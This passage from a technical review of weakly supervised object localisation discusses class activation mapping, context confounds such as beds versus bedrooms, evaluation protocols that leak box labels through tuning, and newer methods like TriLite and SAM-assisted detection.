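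The network without the special rule had the right class among its five guesses for 86.8 per cent of those validation photographs. It also gave an acceptable box for 57.0 per cent of all the photographs, so it located about two thirds of the objects it recognised.

Even rough boxes can improve classification. On photographs of 200 bird species, the method located the bird in 41.0 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent by chance. Cropping each photograph to the predicted box raised the accuracy of naming the species from 63.0 to 67.8 per cent, and using boxes drawn by people raised it to 70.5 per cent.

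The researchers also applied CAM to scenes, using 4,675 fully labelled SUN photographs in ten categories. For each category, they trained a classifier on features from the ImageNet-trained network, then checked which labelled objects overlapped the highlighted regions. The overlapping objects were often typical of the scene, although the paper gives no overall score for this. In a network trained on Places, the most important units for "classroom" respond to blackboards, chairs and tables.

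A scene map doesn't separate the objects it highlights. The map for "classroom" may highlight the blackboard and the chairs together under that one label. A scene network has no output for "chair", so CAM has no weights for making a chair map. To locate chairs, someone would first have to find and name a chair unit, and the 2014 SUN scores showed that such units outline their objects only loosely.

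### Partial objects, merged neighbours and background

The maps for a briard (a dog breed) and a hen highlight the animal's head, and the map for a barbell highlights its plates. These parts are often enough to identify the class, so training puts little pressure on the network to respond to the rest of the object.

Average pooling should reduce this problem, because each additional position that responds raises the score. Max pooling keeps only the highest value of each map, so a response to one part of the object is enough to produce a high score. In practice the difference was modest. GoogLeNet's top-5 localisation error on the validation photographs was 43.0 per cent with average pooling and 45.3 per cent with max pooling, and classification accuracy was nearly equal.

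Drawing accurate boxes around people is especially hard. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Thresholded Heatmap-Guided Proposal Clustering and Negative Certainty Supervision with Enhanced Base Network*, point out that a shirt and trousers of different colours divide the body into separate regions. Detectors trained without boxes then often mark only a head, a hand or a torso. Lowering the heatmap threshold extends the box to the whole body but also joins the regions of people standing side by side, so the best threshold for one person may work badly for a group.

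Background causes a more basic difficulty, which Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) state as a theorem in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. They imagine a network that has learned, for every kind of image patch, the exact probability that the photograph has the label "duck". A threshold on these probabilities can separate ducks from background only if every kind of duck patch has at least as high a probability as every kind of background patch.

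Choe and colleagues give the example of a duck's feet and the water around it. Suppose 80 per cent of water patches come from photographs labelled "duck", but only 60 per cent of patches with orange webbed feet do, because the rest show geese. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. The network has learned the labels correctly, so more photographs of the same kind wouldn't help. Choe and colleagues suggest adding photographs of water without ducks and of ducks with visible feet, both of which need only image labels.

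### A bed or a bedroom?

Scene labels make this confusion likely, because many objects occur almost only in one kind of place. Imagine 1,000 photographs that divide as follows:

| | Bedroom | Another place |
|---|---|---|
| Bed visible | 95 | 5 |
| No bed visible | 5 | 895 |

Suppose a unit responds to the curtains and bedside tables in bedrooms but not to the beds. It fires on 95 of the 100 photographs that contain a bed and on 5 that don't. Its precision and recall as a bed detector are both 95 per cent, and most people who looked at the photographs with its strongest responses would probably conclude that it detects beds.

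Pixel masks reveal this unit if its active region lies on the curtains, but they don't reveal a unit that is active on the bed only when a bedside table is next to it. Such a unit is possible when its receptive field covers most of the photograph.

The ten photographs that show either a bed outside a bedroom or a bedroom without a bed do distinguish these cases. A true bed unit responds to the five beds in other places but not to the five bedrooms without a bed, and the curtain unit does the opposite. However, ten photographs hardly affect an average over 1,000, so a proper test would need many photographs of beds in shops, gardens and hospital wards, and many of bedrooms with the bed edited out.

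Researchers have run tests of this kind on classifiers. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020) reports that standard classifiers do poorly when a category appears away from its usual context. A reproduction, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), gives average precision for attributes of animals with and without the attribute that usually accompanies them:

| Attribute | Usual companion | With companion | Without companion |
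|---|---|---|---|
| White | Ground | 86.3% | 27.5% |
| Tree | Tail | 93.8% | 42.7% |
| Muscle | Black | 79.3% | 10.1% |
| Spots | Long legs | 42.6% | 46.9% |

Most pairs resemble the first three rows, and "spots" is an exception. Rarity may explain part of the difference, since average precision tends to be lower when a test set contains fewer examples, and an attribute appears less often without its usual companion. But drops of 50 points or more make it likely that the classifiers also rely on the companion.

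The original study proposed ways to train a classifier to separate the two. One method raised the score for "tree" without "tail" from 36.5 to 55.0 per cent in the original experiments, but in the reproduction the score fell slightly, from 42.7 to 41.1 per cent. The reproduction found small gains and losses for the other attributes.

There seems to be no published test of this kind on the units of a scene network. The closest evidence is the aeroplane unit in the scene-trained VGG-16, which could pick out aeroplanes in ImageNet photographs. If the unit responded only to airport surroundings, it should have missed aeroplanes in the air. But the researchers didn't sort the photographs by background, so the unit may still depend partly on context.

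### Boxes hidden in the tuning

Weakly supervised localisation means drawing boxes around objects after training on image labels alone. After CAM, researchers tried to make networks respond to whole objects, for example by hiding random patches of the photograph or erasing the most active region during training. Between 2016 and 2019, the best reported accuracy for both naming and locating the object with a single guess rose from 43.6 to 48.7 per cent on ImageNet and from 49.4 to 62.3 per cent on the bird dataset.

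These methods have settings, such as how much of the image to hide and where to set the threshold. Image labels can't show which settings produce better boxes. Choe and colleagues found that researchers had chosen settings by looking at example boxes or by comparing scores on the test photographs. The methods therefore used information about object locations, though in different and mostly unreported amounts.

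To compare them fairly, Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of photographs with boxes or masks for choosing its settings. They tried 30 random settings for each method, network and dataset, and evaluated each at its best threshold. They also used the small set to train a network directly. The figures are averages over three architectures. For ImageNet and the birds, they show how often the box was acceptable when the class was given, and for OpenImages they show average precision over pixels:

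| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always mark the centre | 52.5% | 59.7% | 45.8% |
| CAM | 63.5% | 68.8% | 59.1% |
| Best later method | 63.8% | 70.8% | 59.5% |
| Direct training on the small set | 66.3% | 92.0% | 68.7% |

On ImageNet, three years of later work improved on class activation mapping (CAM) by 0.3 points. The newer methods often spread the map over more of the object, which helps when the threshold is fixed, but CAM does about as well when its threshold can be lowered.

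The centre baseline is also strong. It doesn't use the photograph's content, yet it is only 11 points behind CAM on ImageNet, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

Training directly on the small set of photographs with bounding boxes beat every method that had used the set only for tuning. This took eight to ten of these photographs per class on ImageNet, but only one or two per species on the bird dataset. The birds are an easy case because one box for each of 200 species gives 200 examples of what a bird looks like.

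This protocol still relied on boxes to choose a model and a threshold. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found that CAM's localization accuracy on ImageNet was about 64 per cent when they chose the model with boxes, but about 47 per cent when they chose it by classification accuracy. The lower figure is below the centre baseline, though the baseline's box size was chosen with the true boxes.

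A likely reason is that localisation and classification peak at different times in training. In experiments on bird images, localisation was best early in training and then declined while classification kept improving, so the most accurate classifier was a poor choice for drawing bounding boxes.

Murtaza and colleagues avoided most of the loss by using automatically generated boxes to choose the model. With boxes from CLIP, an image-text model, CAM reached 63.9 per cent. This method needs no hand-drawn boxes on the validation photographs, but it relies on what CLIP learned from millions of captions. They also note that some newer studies still used the test set to choose their models.

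### Localisation without boxes in 2026

Newer methods locate objects more accurately. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) reports acceptable boxes for 77.9 per cent of ImageNet photographs when the class is given, compared with 59.0 per cent for CAM on VGG-16.

TriLite builds on DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on 142 million unlabeled images. TriLite leaves this network unchanged and trains a small module to divide each photograph into foreground, background and an ambiguous remainder. Training pushes the module to select a foreground from which a classifier can predict the image label, and penalizes the module if the classifier can also predict the label from the background. The ambiguous part can include other noticeable things, such as the person holding the object.

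Most of the progress seems to come from the features the transformer learned beforehand. TriLite reached 71.7 per cent with a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, 73.2 with one trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels, and 77.9 with DINOv2. By comparison, adding the ambiguous part and the background penalty to a simpler version gained 1.4 points. Labels therefore contribute less to finding an object's extent than one might expect, although TriLite still needs them to train its module. The researchers also tuned the penalty's weight on a validation set, so the result may still depend indirectly on boxes.

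TriLite still makes the old errors. It draws one box around several apples, and in pictures of basketballs, skis and pots it can highlight a large area of the surroundings instead of the object. Its map also isn't specific to a class, so if a photograph contains a dog and a bicycle, the map doesn't show which region is the dog and which is the bicycle.

### Counting, tight boxes and rare objects

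These localisation tests are easier than object detection, since they require only one good box per photograph. Guo and colleagues attempt full detection, using labels that list every class present in a photograph. These labels contain more information about objects than a scene label does.

A separate program proposes about 2,000 boxes per photograph, and the network learns to score them so that at least one fits each class in the label. The method chooses boxes for further training by combining a low and a high threshold on a heat map, which helps it cover whole objects without merging neighbouring ones. On PASCAL VOC 2007, its average precision over 20 classes is 58.5 per cent.

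Part of this result depends on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on a very large number of masks, because the best maps use its outlines. Using SAM to propose the boxes as well raises the score to 63.5 per cent. With ordinary CAM maps, the score is 49.6 per cent, only 3.2 points better than with no map. The method doesn't train on hand-drawn boxes, but people helped produce the masks SAM learned from.

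Counting objects remains difficult because the label "chair" is the same for one chair and for ten. A class score in CAM doesn't reveal the number, since one large, strong response can have the same average as several small ones. On the VOC training photographs, Guo and colleagues' method located at least one chair in 50.3 per cent of those that contained chairs. On the test photographs, where it had to find every chair, its average precision for chairs was 26.5 per cent. For people, the two figures were 81.3 and 52.9 per cent.

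The boxes also often fit loosely. On COCO, which has 80 classes and more crowded pictures, the best version without SAM's proposed boxes has an average precision of 30.1 per cent when a box needs an IoU of 0.5 to count as correct, but 14.7 per cent when it needs 0.75. Averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, its average precision is 25.8 per cent on large objects and 5.2 per cent on small ones.

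These benchmarks reveal little about rare objects because most of their classes are common things with many training photographs. *State and Scene Enhanced Prototypes for Weakly Supervised Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2025) notes that work on detection from image labels has traditionally covered only categories seen in training, and that new categories bring further difficulties. The context problem is also worse for rare objects, since a handful of photographs may all show the object in the same surroundings. A network trained on scene labels may not develop a unit for an object that doesn't help to identify a place, as happened with cushions in 2014.
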